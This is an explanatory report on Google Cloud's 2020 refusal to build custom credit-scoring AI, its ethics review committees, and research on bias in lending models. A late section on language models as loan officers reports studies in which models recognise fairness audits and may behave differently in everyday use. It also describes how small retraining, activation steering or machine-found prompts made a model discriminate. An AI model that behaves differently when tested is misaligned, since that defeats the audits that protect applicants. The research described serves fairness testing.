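# Google Cloud's 2020 refusal to build a credit-scoring AI

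## What Google Cloud turned down in 2020

In October 2020, a review committee at Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to other organizations, voted against building an AI system to help a financial firm decide whom to lend money to. The committee feared that the system would repeat past discrimination, including by race and gender, and halted all custom work of this kind until Google could deal with the risk. The decision became public on September 8, 2021, in *Money, mimicry and mind control* (Dave and Dastin, 2021), a Reuters article that drew on interviews with the company's ethics executives.

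The committee declined to have Google build lending models for its customers, but it did not stop customers from building their own with Google's tools.

### Credit scoring, disparate impact and custom AI

Creditworthiness is a lender's judgment of how likely a person or business is to repay a loan. Credit scoring turns data about an applicant into a number that predicts repayment. In a small example from a Google training exercise, the learner uploads a table of past borrowers showing each one's age, income, loan size and whether they defaulted. The software looks for patterns that connect age, income and loan size to default, so nobody writes a lending rule by hand. For a new applicant aged 40 with an income of about 45,000 and a loan of about 3,900, the finished model returns a probability of repayment above 99.999%.

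On test data, the model in the exercise correctly identifies all of the borrowers who repaid and 87% of those who defaulted. The exercise uses no data on sex or ethnicity, so a lender cannot tell from these figures whether the model favors men over women or one ethnic group over another.

Even without such data, a rule or model can have a disparate impact, meaning that it treats everyone alike on its face but leaves a protected group worse off. For example, a lender might refuse everyone below a certain income. The cutoff is the same for all applicants, but if one ethnic group earns less than another on average, the lender refuses a larger share of that group. This can happen without the lender intending it or knowing about it.

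American law barred lenders from using practices that had discriminatory effects and "no legitimate business justification", according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). A lender could therefore defend an income cutoff by arguing that income bears on repayment. The text behind this rule, in the federal regulation on equal credit, dated from 1977 and stayed largely the same until 2026, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center. So an American lender that used a model with unjustified disparate impact in 2020 ran a legal risk as well as an ethical one.

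The federal consumer finance regulator has since removed the rule, effective July 21, 2026, as the law firm Venable explains in *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Two organizations, represented by the National Consumer Law Center and the Legal Defense Fund, sued over the change in October 2026.

Custom AI is a system that Google builds for one customer. With a general platform, Google instead rents out machines and software, and the customer builds the model. Google's tutorial *Analyzing a financial ML model deployed on Cloud AI Platform* shows how this works with a lending example. The reader loads a public set of mortgage applications, about two-thirds of them successful, and trains a model to predict which applications lenders approve. The model is right about 87% of the time, and the exercise costs about a dollar. *Introducing the What-If Tool for Cloud AI Platform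 models*, by Google employees Robinson and Wexler, uses the same kind of mortgage-approval model to present a new feature of the platform.

In the tutorial, the reader makes the choices that determine how fair the model will be, such as which records to use, what to predict and where to set the cutoff for approval. In a custom project, Google's engineers would make or share those choices, so the company would find it harder to treat the result as the customer's responsibility.

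### The AI Principles of 2018

The committee worked under the AI Principles, Google's rules for its own use of AI, published in June 2018. They consist of seven objectives and a list of applications that the company would not pursue. In the second objective, "Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias," Google promised to try to prevent "unjust impacts", especially ones tied to personal characteristics that it considered sensitive. Its examples included income, race, gender and nationality.

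Lenders need to consider income to judge well whether a borrower can repay, so almost any credit score treats people differently by income, which is one of the characteristics on Google's list. Whether a score violates the objective then depends entirely on what counts as "unjust". Google conceded in the same passage that distinguishing fair from unfair biases is not always simple.

The list of applications that Google said it would not pursue had four entries:

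- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, except where Google believes that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks
- weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- tools for surveillance that breaches international norms
- anything whose purpose conflicts with human rights or with broadly recognized rules of international law

Credit scoring is not among the applications that Google's AI principles rule out, partly because the principles came out of a dispute over weapons and surveillance. In a companion statement about its cloud business, published the same day as the principles, Google linked the need for them to a contract with the US Department of Defense, under which it had used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Critics were calling on the company to cancel that contract.

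The first entry, on technologies likely to cause overall harm, has an exception, and applying the entry to credit scoring would still require weighing benefits against risks. Dave and Dastin do not report that the committee tried to apply this entry, and Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) cites the objective on unfair bias instead. The refusal was therefore a judgment, and a committee with different members or a more hopeful view of the technology could have approved the project without breaking any listed ban.

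In May 2021, Tracy Pizzo Frey, who ran Google Cloud's work on responsible AI, said in *Responsible AI with Craig Wiley and Tracy Frey*, an episode of the company's GCP Podcast, that written values are "not going to be a set of decision making words." She thought each use had to be looked at separately, with fairness defined anew each time. She did not expect everyone to agree with the outcomes, but hoped people would at least respect the process.

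The principles also gave Google grounds, from the start, for being stricter about AI it built to order than about what customers built on its platform. Under the seventh objective, Google said it would consider whether it was providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for customers or developing custom solutions. In the companion statement, the company acknowledged that it could not control everything customers did with its technology.

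### From the proposal to the pause

According to Dave and Dastin, a financial services company approached Google Cloud in September 2020 with a proposal to use AI to assess people's creditworthiness. The company thought AI could do this better than other methods. The project seemed to suit Google Cloud, which already sold AI tools for tasks such as spotting abnormal transactions and counted Deutsche Bank, HSBC and BNY Mellon among its clients. Google Cloud also expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold in it.

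Several weeks of internal discussion followed. The decision fell to the Deal Review Committee, known to staff as Lemonaid, which reviewed custom AI projects for single customers. Its roughly 20 members included managers, social scientists and engineers. They voted unanimously against the project at an October meeting, Pizzo Frey told Reuters.

Their reason was that the system would have to learn from past data, and past lending around the world includes discrimination against people of color and other marginalized groups. The two Google exercises described above show how a model could reproduce that discrimination. The mortgage model learns to predict approval, so it learns to imitate earlier lenders. If those lenders turned away good applicants from one group, the model learns to do the same. The loan-risk model could also be biased, although it learns from repayment, which looks safer.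 Only people who received a loan have a repayment record, so the data don't show whether applicants whom lenders wrongly refused would have repaid.

Pizzo Frey described a similar gap on the podcast, using groceries as her example and not mentioning credit. If residents of a poor neighborhood have been traveling elsewhere to buy fresh produce, a supermarket chain that forecasts demand from past sales will see little demand there and stock even less. The size of the effect in real lending data would have to be measured. Dave and Dastin do not report that the committee measured it, or mention any prototype on which it could have done so.

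Over the previous year the committee had already rejected three similar proposals, including one from a credit card company and one from a business lender. Pizzo Frey and her counterpart in sales were by then eager for a broader ruling. Even a negative ruling would have spared sales staff from working on deals that the committee was going to reject.

The committee then adopted a policy of passing over all financial services deals related to creditworthiness until it could resolve its concerns. In the text sent to staff, quoted by Dave and Dastin, Google Cloud called the technology "highly sensitive" and said that research into combating unfair bias first had to catch up with its ambitions to widen access to financial services. "Until that time," it said, "we are not in a position to deploy solutions." The committee also told the sales team that Google Cloud aimed to start developing credit-related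 applications someday.

So from the beginning, the policy could be lifted once the research caught up. The published passages do not include a test for deciding when that has happened or a date for reviewing the question, and they name nobody outside Google who would have a say.

### How much weight the account can bear

Almost everything in this chronology comes from Google. Dave and Dastin base their article on interviews with the people in charge of AI ethics at three companies, and their main source for the lending case is Pizzo Frey, who sat on two of Google Cloud's ethics committees. She was in a position to know what happened, but she was also describing her own work to the press when Google and its competitors had strong reason to look careful.

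The quoted policy is the best-supported part of the account. It was written down and sent to the sales staff, so many people inside the company could easily have contradicted a false description. The unanimous vote, the weeks of discussion and the committee's reasoning have weaker support, because they rest on what participants chose to tell. The figure of billions of dollars a year was Google's own expectation for a whole market. The article gives no value for the deal that the committee turned down, so nobody outside the company can work out from that figure how much money Google gave up in October 2020. Google may also have seen the loss as a delay, since it meant to enter the market later.

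The customer, the credit card company and the business lender all remain unnamed, and none of them confirms the story in the article. Because the customer is anonymous, outsiders cannot ask it the most useful questions: what data it had proposed to use, which country it lent in, and whether another supplier built the same system for it. The last question matters a good deal, because if the customer went to a competitor, Google's refusal protected its own conscience and reputation more than it protected borrowers.

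Coverage of the case in several outlets comes from a single Reuters report, so it adds no independent evidence. Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, carried the Reuters text, and Euronews ran an edited version, titled *Voice mimicry and mind control*, that leaves out the three earlier rejections.

Dave and Dastin spoke to outsiders about company ethics committees in general. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, an advocacy group, favored external oversight and thought it unrealistic to expect such committees to become transparent and independent. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who had held hearings on algorithms in financial services, suggested a more commercial motive for restraint. He said technology firms may be "staying out deliberately until there are clear rules of road" in some sensitive areas. That would fit the lending case quite well, though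 Foster was not speaking about it specifically. The companies said that acting responsibly was in their financial interest. The article also reports that Microsoft restricted the use of its voice-imitation software and that IBM rejected a client's request for customized facial recognition.

Later statements by Google agree with the outline. In January 2022 Andrew Moore, who led AI and industry solutions at Google Cloud, described the Deal Review Committee to Kahn (2022), in *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’*. He said that one customer wanted software to judge how stressed callers to a support line were from their breathing and tone of voice, and that Google had avoided the work because of the danger of racial or ethnic bias. He did not mention lending. His example makes it more believable that the committee turned away paying customers for such reasons, but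 he too was a Google executive describing his own company. Google's progress update from late 2021 confirms the pause, but puts the committee at four senior executives, whereas Reuters reported about 20 members.

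## How the review worked and what Google disclosed

Google described its review process several times between 2020 and 2022, in enough detail to show how a proposal like the lending project would move from first contact to decision. Its main account of the lending case is a single paragraph from late 2021, which differs in places from what the company's executives told Reuters.

### From intake to escalation

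Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated one-page chart, divides a review into intake, analysis, decision and adjustment. At intake, any team could ask for advice, and reviewers also searched upcoming research papers and product ideas for projects that needed a closer look. They searched customer deals too, according to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020). Tracy Pizzo Frey, who later spoke to Reuters, wrote in *Taking care of business with Responsible AI* (2020) that Google Cloud reviewed custom projects well before the customer signed. She published the post on September 1, 2020, the same month the lending proposal arrived.

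Reviewers identified the AI Principles relevant to the project and weighed the size and reach of its possible benefits and harms. A lending system raises questions under several principles. The accountability objective calls for explanations and a chance to appeal, which a refused applicant would want, and the privacy objective affects which records a lender may feed into the model. In its account of the credit reviews, Google gave only its conclusion on unfair bias.

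Reviewers also consulted in-house specialists in privacy, security and fairness, and compared each project with earlier decisions, much as courts use case law. Google kept a library of past cases for this purpose and revisited them as new solutions appeared.

The reviewers then decided whether Google should pursue the project. They could ask for design changes or technical tests, such as a check for unfair bias, and consult outside advisers. Managers approved the agreed changes, which became part of the development plan. Hard cases that might affect several products went to a council of senior executives, which could order large changes or stop the project. Its ruling could serve as a precedent.

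### Two Cloud committees and an executive council

Google arranged its reviewers in three tiers. Product teams had their own specialists in privacy, user experience, and trust and safety. The middle tier consisted of a central Responsible Innovation team and committees for particular parts of the business, including one for health and two for Google Cloud. The top tier was the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), a rotating group of senior product, research and business executives that handled escalated and precedent-setting cases and made policies covering several product areas.

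In Google Cloud, the Product Review Committee, nicknamed Iced Tea, reviewed AI products that Google meant to sell to many customers. It assessed each product's benefits and harms under each of Google's AI principles, held a live discussion and produced a plan for making the product comply. Andrew Moore gave Kahn the example of software that detects whether factory workers are wearing safety equipment. Moore asked whether managers could use this seemingly harmless software to block a union, or a repressive government could use it to track dissidents. Google had been wary of developing it.

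The Deal Review Committee, or Lemonaid, reviewed early-stage deals in which Google would build something beyond its standard products. Frey explained that the standard products had already been reviewed, so the committee could concentrate on custom uses. This saves work but leaves a gap for credit. Google's general platform can pass product review on its own merits, and if a lender then builds its own credit model there, Lemonaid has no custom deal to review.

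The ATRC's 2020 decision on emotion recognition left a similar gap. It held back new services that infer feelings from faces, partly because people in different cultures associate facial cues with different emotions, Reuters reported. But Google had released a service in 2015 that sorted photos of faces into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise, and Iced Tea did not begin reviewing it until 2021. Neither Reuters nor Google reported that the lending case reached the ATRC.

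### What Google published about credit

In its 2021 progress update, Google used credit as an example of how its committees build on each other's decisions. Google said its concern about unfairness in judging credit risk dated to 2017, the year before it published the AI Principles. In 2019 the Product Review Committee considered whether Google Cloud should offer a creditworthiness product. It concluded that such a product, "built with today's technologies and data", could create a disparate impact related to gender, race and other marginalized groups, and so conflict with the AI Principles' objective on unfair bias. The committee reviewed the question again in mid-2020 and reached the same conclusion.

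In 2020 the Deal Review Committee evaluated multiple proposals for custom AI to assess creditworthiness. It considered each one's particular use and decided not to pursue "many of these". Google then paused development of custom AI related to creditworthiness across Google Cloud until it could appropriately mitigate the risks. The pause began in 2020 and was still in force when Google wrote the update. Google also said it hoped AI would one day help provide access to credit.

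Given this history, the October vote looks less sudden than it does in the Reuters account. Google Cloud had already refused twice to build a credit product for the general market, and a custom system for one lender would probably have learned from similar data. Oddly, though, the deal committee was still reviewing custom proposals one by one in 2020, after the product committee had judged the available technology and data inadequate. That judgment evidently did not bind the deal committee, whose members may have thought a narrower use could avoid the problem.

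Google's wording also leaves the strength of the evidence unclear. The product committee found that a credit product "could" have a disparate impact, but Google mentioned no experiment supporting that prediction.

### Where the two accounts differ

| | Reuters, September 2021 | Google, late 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Deal committee | About 20 managers, social scientists and engineers | Four senior executives from different functions |
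| Decision | Unanimous vote against the project | All four members must agree on every decision |
| Custom proposals | Reports only rejections | Multiple proposals, "many" not pursued |
| Policy | Skip all financial services deals related to creditworthiness | Pause development of custom AI related to creditworthiness |

The two descriptions of the policy are mostly consistent. Lemonaid reviewed only custom work, so "all" the creditworthiness deals it reviewed were custom deals. The descriptions still differ slightly. If a furniture chain wanted a custom model to decide who may pay in installments, Google's wording would cover it, but the chain might not count as a financial services customer. Only the full policy text could settle such a case.

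Google's decision rule makes the unanimous vote less remarkable. If every decision needed all members to agree, the committee could only decide unanimously, and a lasting disagreement would presumably have gone to more senior executives. However, Google described this rule in late 2021 and did not say when it took effect.

The size of the committee is harder to explain. Perhaps only four executives could vote and the others advised them. Google wrote that other staff helped inform the discussions, and in its 2020 update it said the deal committee had "a clear quorum structure". But in the Reuters account, about 20 people voted. Google may also have shrunk the committee after October 2020, but Moore told Kahn in January 2022 that both committees consisted of engineers, managers and social scientists, which sounds more like the larger group. The committee's size remains unclear from the published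 accounts. It matters because a unanimous vote by 20 people with varied jobs would be stronger evidence that the objections were sound than one by four executives, since the larger group is more likely to include a dissenter.

Google's word "many" leaves open whether the committee approved some custom credit projects in 2020, and whether other proposals were withdrawn by customers or still pending when the pause began. Neither account settles this. Dave and Dastin counted three rejections before the one in October. If Google built any of the projects, it did not report what became of them.

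### What Google left out

Reuters had not reported the customer's name or data, or the standard for lifting the pause, and Google did not disclose them in its progress update. Google also did not publish the full text of the policy or the results of any test for bias.

Frey had defended selective disclosure a month before the vote. She wrote that openness about every decision would conflict with Google's privacy commitments and that she did not think it was necessary. She believed people could trust a company if they understood how it made its decisions. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold a customer's name and data, but it does not explain the missing standard, which concerns Google's own conduct. Without that standard, outsiders understand the steps of the process but cannot predict what would change the decision.

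Google could have reported the decision within about two months, in its 2020 update, which it published that December, according to a 2021 Google blog post. In the update's main text, the company described both Cloud committees and gave three sample reviews: face recognition on a home device, celebrity recognition, and a research paper on fooling deepfake detectors. All three projects went ahead with safeguards or restrictions. Google did not mention credit in the main text or in the 2021 post, although in the post it did report refusing models that generate realistic human faces. Its own written account of the credit decisions came after the Reuters article.

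The subject mostly disappears after 2021. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) and *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) do not mention the credit case in their main text, though the 2023 update lists finance among the areas of particular focus in Google's reviews of generative AI. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) does not mention credit in its explanation of the company's launch reviews. In these documents, the last confirmation that the pause was in force dates from late 2021.

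### A general rule from a case-by-case process

Frey also advised other companies against using an ethics checklist. She had tried to write a decision tree to separate acceptable uses of AI from unacceptable ones, but concluded that it was impossible because the right answer depends on the combination of technology, data, use and setting, which "may be similar, but are never the same". About a month later, her colleagues on the deal committee adopted a rule to decide all creditworthiness deals the same way.

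Google explained in its 2020 update that repeated cases involving one technology could lead to a general policy. For example, after several reviews of text-to-speech software, the executive council decided not to release such models as open source because of the risk of misuse. The credit rule likewise came after two product reviews and at least four rejected deals.

A fixed rule also spares reviewers the same argument each time a large customer appears. But Google would turn away without examination a proposal that had unusually good data, or one designed to find reliable borrowers whom lenders had overlooked, even though such differences matter by Frey's own reasoning.

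Frey's post also points to a difficulty in lifting the pause. She described alignment with the principles as often "unquantifiable, subjective, culturally relative". If she is right, no bias measurement could show by itself that Google had mitigated the risks well enough, and somebody at the company would have to make that judgment.

### The independence objection

Rights activists objected to this arrangement, telling Reuters that companies should not decide alone on matters with broad social consequences, that internal committees cannot be truly independent, and that competitive pressure limits how open they can be. Jascha Galaski doubted that the committees could change but said that transparent and independent ones might be better than any other solution.

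The companies replied that they would welcome clear regulation, which they compared to car safety rules, if it was flexible enough to keep up with innovation. Neither this reply nor their appeal to financial self-interest really answers the objection. A company can support regulation and still be the only judge of its own projects until a law takes effect, and financial self-interest favors restraint only when it is profitable.

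The objection has some force in Google Cloud's case. When Frey described the reviews in September 2020, she was director of product strategy and operations for Cloud AI, so a leading figure in the ethics process also helped to plan the unit's products. But the committee did turn down business that Google Cloud wanted. It also saw proposals before there was a contract, when a regulator would be unlikely to know about them. Google could invite outside experts into a review, but neither account of the lending case mentions any.

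Congressman Bill Foster saw another reason for outside rules. He told Reuters that companies asked to give up profits for social goals worry about their shareholders and competitors, whereas a law would put all vendors on an equal footing. The European Union's AI Act, then a draft, would have required companies to vet high-risk applications, including credit scoring.

### The facial recognition precedent

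In 2018 the ATRC backed a proposal from Cloud's product reviewers not to offer general-purpose facial recognition until Google had worked through the technical and policy questions. The council advised the team to look for narrow uses instead, which led to Celebrity Recognition, a product that helps media companies organize and search their large content libraries.

Before the release, Google tested the tool extensively for fairness and commissioned a human rights assessment from BSR, a nonprofit that advises businesses. BSR warned that customers might repurpose the tool for surveillance. Google reported in its 2020 update that the product team adopted BSR's recommendations. The team wrote specific terms of service, defined "celebrity" narrowly, restricted access to vetted customers and let celebrities opt out. Customers cannot add people to the list of celebrities. Google sought the ATRC's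 approval before releasing the tool.

The credit pause resembles the 2018 decision, since Google refused a broad category of work but meant to return to it. With Celebrity Recognition, the main worry was that someone would use the tool for another purpose, so Google could reduce the danger by controlling who used it and whom it recognized. But a credit model can do harm even when it works as the lender intended. Vetting the lender would not remove past discrimination from its records, so Google would need to correct the data or the model.

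Google reversed course more quickly on Imagen, its text-to-image model. In 2022 it decided not to release Imagen publicly without further safeguards, after finding in a preliminary assessment that the model encoded social biases and stereotypes. In 2023 Google reported that a limited number of Cloud customers could use a watermarking feature for Imagen's pictures.

### The review bodies after 2021

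In 2022 Google moved the central Responsible Innovation team into its company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity. The ATRC remained the top tier, and Google Cloud kept two types of assessment. Google also introduced an updated framework that defined risk as a harm's magnitude multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. Under this framework, reviewers also considered the harm of not launching a technology. For credit, they would have to count both the people a biased model would refuse and those who might have obtained a loan through a better model.

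By 2023 Google was making its AI reviews part of enterprise risk management, its general system for handling business risks. It carried out more than 500 reviews that year, over twice as many as the year before, most of them about putting generative AI into products. In the main text of that year's update, Google referred generally to oversight by senior management, without naming the ATRC or the Deal Review Committee. Google said Cloud's Responsible AI team helped customers manage their own risks. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) aligned its account of risk management with a framework from NIST, the American standards agency.

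By February 2026, a forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, was approving the release of new models. Other forums and central experts reviewed applications before launch. A newer body, the AGI Futures Council, brought together senior managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It advised on the long-term risks and opportunities of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities).

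Google did not mention the two Cloud committees or the ATRC in this description, though they may still exist under the same or different names. The forums Google now describes review models and applications before launch, whereas Lemonaid reviewed deals before anyone had signed a contract or built anything.

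## Evidence on bias in AI credit scoring

The committee rejected the lending project because the model would have to learn from a history that includes discrimination. Economists and computer scientists have since tested that concern on real loans and found only partial support for it. Lending models often produce unequal results for different groups, but the size and even the direction of the bias depend on the lender, the group and the definition of fairness.

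### How a model discriminates without knowing race or sex

A lender that deletes race and sex from its records still holds information about them, because other entries, called proxy variables, are correlated with them. In a segregated city, for example, an address reveals a good deal about a person's race. For the audit in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), an American online lending platform estimated its borrowers' race from their surnames and places of residence, and their sex from their first names. A flexible model with similar data could learn the same patterns without anyone intending it.

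A model can also become biased by learning to imitate past lending decisions, as the one in Google's mortgage exercise does. Those decisions can include many wrongful rejections. Robert Bartlett and three other economists estimated that discrimination by American loan officers led to the rejection of 0.74 to 1.3 million minority mortgage applicants between 2009 and 2015, according to *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* (2019), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

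A model that predicts repayment has no repayment records for rejected applicants. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) worked around this gap in two ways. They checked whether rejected mortgage applicants later defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. They also observed borrowers whom American banks would normally have refused, because the banks lend more freely just before a certain regulatory examination.

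"How Costly Is Noise?", a 2021 paper by Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson, used records on 50 million American consumers to measure how well a common credit score ranked mortgage applicants by their risk of default. The score did 7% to 9% worse for minority or low-income applicants than for others. The paper attributes this gap mainly to thin credit files, which contain few loans or only a few years of history. A less accurate score hurts reliable borrowers in particular, because lenders are less able to tell them apart from risky ones.

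Blattner and Nelson trained separate credit-scoring models for each group and gave disadvantaged groups more weight in training, but the difference in accuracy between groups hardly changed. In a simulation of the mortgage market, making the scores equally precise for everyone cut the gap in approval rates by about half. Lenders would need better data to make scores that precise, and people who cannot get credit have trouble building the record that would qualify them for it.

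### Why a lender has to choose a measure of fairness

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a loan. In group A 800 would repay, and in group B 600 would. The first two columns of figures below show a model's decisions. The last column shows what happens if the lender adjusts the model to treat B's repayers and defaulters as it treats A's.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B after adjustment |
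|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 720 of 800 (90%) | 480 of 600 (80%) | 540 of 600 (90%) |
| Defaulters approved | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| All applicants approved | 76% | 52% | 62% |
| Share of approved borrowers who default | 5% | 8% | 13% |

The demographic parity difference is the gap between the two groups' approval rates, here 0.76 − 0.52 = 0.24. The equalized odds difference is the larger of two gaps in approval rates between the groups, one among people who would repay and the other among people who would default. Both gaps are 0.10 in this example, so the equalized odds difference is 0.10.

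The adjustment brings the equalized odds difference down to zero, but group A's approval rate is still 14 points higher. That remaining gap is the product of two numbers. One is the model's separation, meaning its approval rate for repayers minus its approval rate for defaulters. The other is the difference between the groups' repayment rates:

(0.90 − 0.20) × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.14

The gap disappears only if the groups repay at the same rate, or if the model approves defaulters as often as repayers, which would make it useless. To match group A's approval rate of 76%, the lender would have to approve 760 people in group B, where only 600 would repay. At least 160 borrowers would default, and many of them would end up worse off.

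The last row of the table points to a third standard, calibration, under which people with the same score should default at the same rate whatever their group. When groups repay at different rates, this standard too conflicts with equalized odds, unless the score predicts repayment perfectly. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2025) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million Americans. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of White people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt within four years. By calibration, the score was therefore too high for Black people. But among people who did not fall behind, Black people's scores had been 71 points lower on average than White people's, so by a standard similar to equalized odds, the score was too low for Black people.

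A lender therefore has to decide which kind of fairness to pursue. A literature review in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) cites work that favors equalized odds, or equal error rates, in credit scoring because it accounts for both wrongful rejections and wrongful approvals, which have different costs. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes a comparison in which different definitions of fairness led to markedly different profits and levels of access to credit.

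### What researchers knew around 2020

The research was mixed when the committee voted. Bartlett and his coauthors had studied mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies. The guarantee protects the lender against default, so any difference in rates between borrowers with the same credit score and the same loan size relative to the home's value comes from the lender's pricing. In the 2019 version of the study, Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more than comparable borrowers on purchase mortgages (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). With online lenders that used algorithms, they paid 5.3 basis points more. In-person lenders also rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference.

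These results gave Google some reason to take the project. But the advantage of algorithms looked smaller in the final version of the study, *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022). Online lenders' racial gaps in interest rates were now similar to other lenders' on mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller only on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration.

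*Predictably unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022), in circulation since 2017, was less encouraging. It compared a traditional statistical model with machine learning on about 10 million American mortgages from 2009 to 2013. About 65% of White and Asian borrowers looked less risky under machine learning, against about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers. Most of the difference came from the new model's greater flexibility, and less from its ability to infer a borrower's race from other data. So a lender that removed every proxy for race would still have seen unequal gains. The researchers also found that machine learning would help some people in disadvantaged groups get a mortgage.

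### Newer evidence from real loans

Coots and colleagues had access to every variable that the online platform used to judge risk. They examined 79,251 personal loans from 2019 and compared the profitability of loans to different groups. If a lender prices risk correctly, these loans should earn similar returns. An unusually high return on loans to one group suggests that the lender charged that group too much.

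Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, so women paid too much for their level of risk. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, so Black borrowers paid relatively little for their risk. The platform withheld its own risk score, but the researchers trained a model on the same data without race or sex, and it made errors that fit this pattern, overestimating women's risk and underestimating Black borrowers' risk.

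The errors against women are the kind of harm that Google's committee feared, but the model's errors favored Black borrowers. Adding race and sex to the model removed the errors, which raised women's approval rate by 1.5 percentage points and lowered Black applicants' by 3. American law forbids lenders to use race or sex in this way. The audit covers one platform and tests only loan pricing, so it would not detect a lender that wrongly turned people away.

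An accurate model can still pass on earlier disadvantage. In a newer version of their study, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) found that income and wealth explain at most 10% to 35% of the differences in repayment between groups, and that childhood surroundings account for at least half of the differences between hometowns. A lender that predicts default correctly will turn some people away partly because of where they grew up. Better prediction does not settle the moral question of whether that is "unjust" under Google's principles.

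Bakker and colleagues also found that late payments explain much more of the racial gap in credit scores than a lack of early credit does. Thin files are a weaker explanation because 91% of Americans have a credit file by age 30, with little difference by race, and Black 30-year-olds have about 10 accounts on file, compared with 11 for White 30-year-olds.

### Language models as loan officers

A lender could now ask for a system built on today's large language models, which were not available to the customer in 2020. These models usually predict default from tabular data less well than specialized models do, so lenders are more likely to use them to read documents or advise staff.

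For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Stein and colleagues gave language models real mortgage applications and changed only the applicant's stated race and credit score. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, and suggested interest rates 35 basis points higher. Eight models from three companies showed similar patterns. When the researchers told the model to "use no bias", the approval gap disappeared and the interest rate gap fell to 14 basis points.

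A lender would not normally state an applicant's race, so the effect of names is more relevant. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) found that, in the 1,000 applications they used, a name most people perceive as Black lowered the approval rate by 1.3 percentage points. That is much less than 8.5 points, but it would still lead a large lender to turn away many people.

Newer models did better in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), which tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 40,726 requests involving applications for jobs, loans and emergency care. In the main comparisons, the applications differed only in the names. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference between groups. However, the test used only 12 credit files and could not rule out a small penalty when the models ranked loan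 applicants against each other. The models almost always recognized the fairness test when they saw identical applications side by side, so a lender that audits its system this way may learn little about how the system behaves in everyday use.

Equal approval rates can also hide a weakness inside the model. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England tested Google's open model Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was associated with Black or white people. The model approved both groups at equal rates. They then measured the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two sets of names and added it to the activity for applicants with white-sounding names. Adding it at some points in the network turned nearly all approvals into denials.

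No lender would do this to its own model, so the experiment does not show that Gemma 3 discriminates in normal use. But the researchers also produced consistent bias by retraining fewer than 6,000 of the model's billions of parameters, and another AI system found prompts that led the model to disfavor Black applicants without telling it to. A supplier doing custom work usually retrains a model or writes detailed instructions for it, so it would have to repeat the fairness tests after each such change.

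Bias can also arise before the loan decision. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, includes bank statements with transfers from named people. Seven models labeled transfers from people with English names as foreign in 15.7% of cases. For other names, the rate was 58.3 percentage points higher on average. The researchers' improved agent still had a gap of 33.1 points.

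### Bank Rakyat Indonesia's experiment

Bank Rakyat Indonesia, which lends mainly to small businesses, worked with universities on credit scoring. *Collaborative ML research projects within a single cloud environment* (Rachman and Yustiawan, 2024), published on Google Cloud's website, reports that the team reduced bias using reduction algorithms, which retrain a model under a fairness constraint, and post-processing, which adjusts a finished model's decisions. The demographic parity difference fell from 0.127 to 0.0004, and the equalized odds difference fell from 0.09 to 0.01.

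Rachman and Yustiawan, who both worked for the bank, do not say which groups they compared, how many applicants they had, or how much the correction reduced accuracy or profit. They describe the work as "still in the research and exploration stage".

In the worked example, the correction could greatly reduce the model's separation, meaning its ability to tell repayers from defaulters. Unequal treatment of the groups' repayers and of their defaulters can explain at most 0.09 of the original approval gap of 0.127. The remaining 0.037 or more must come from the difference in the groups' repayment rates multiplied by the model's separation. After the correction, that product could be no larger than about 0.01. Adjusting a model does not change how many people would repay, so if a single model achieved both final figures on the same applicants, its separation must have fallen by more than half.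 The team may instead have tuned one model for each measure, in which case there may be no model that did well on both.

### The cost of refusing

A lender that cannot get an AI model keeps relying on its loan officers and older scores, which are also biased. In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) compared a widely used American credit score with a machine learning model and found that the standard score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores. The new model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers, and on average it ranked them higher. This evidence suggests that a refusal could hurt some of the people Google's committee wanted to protect.

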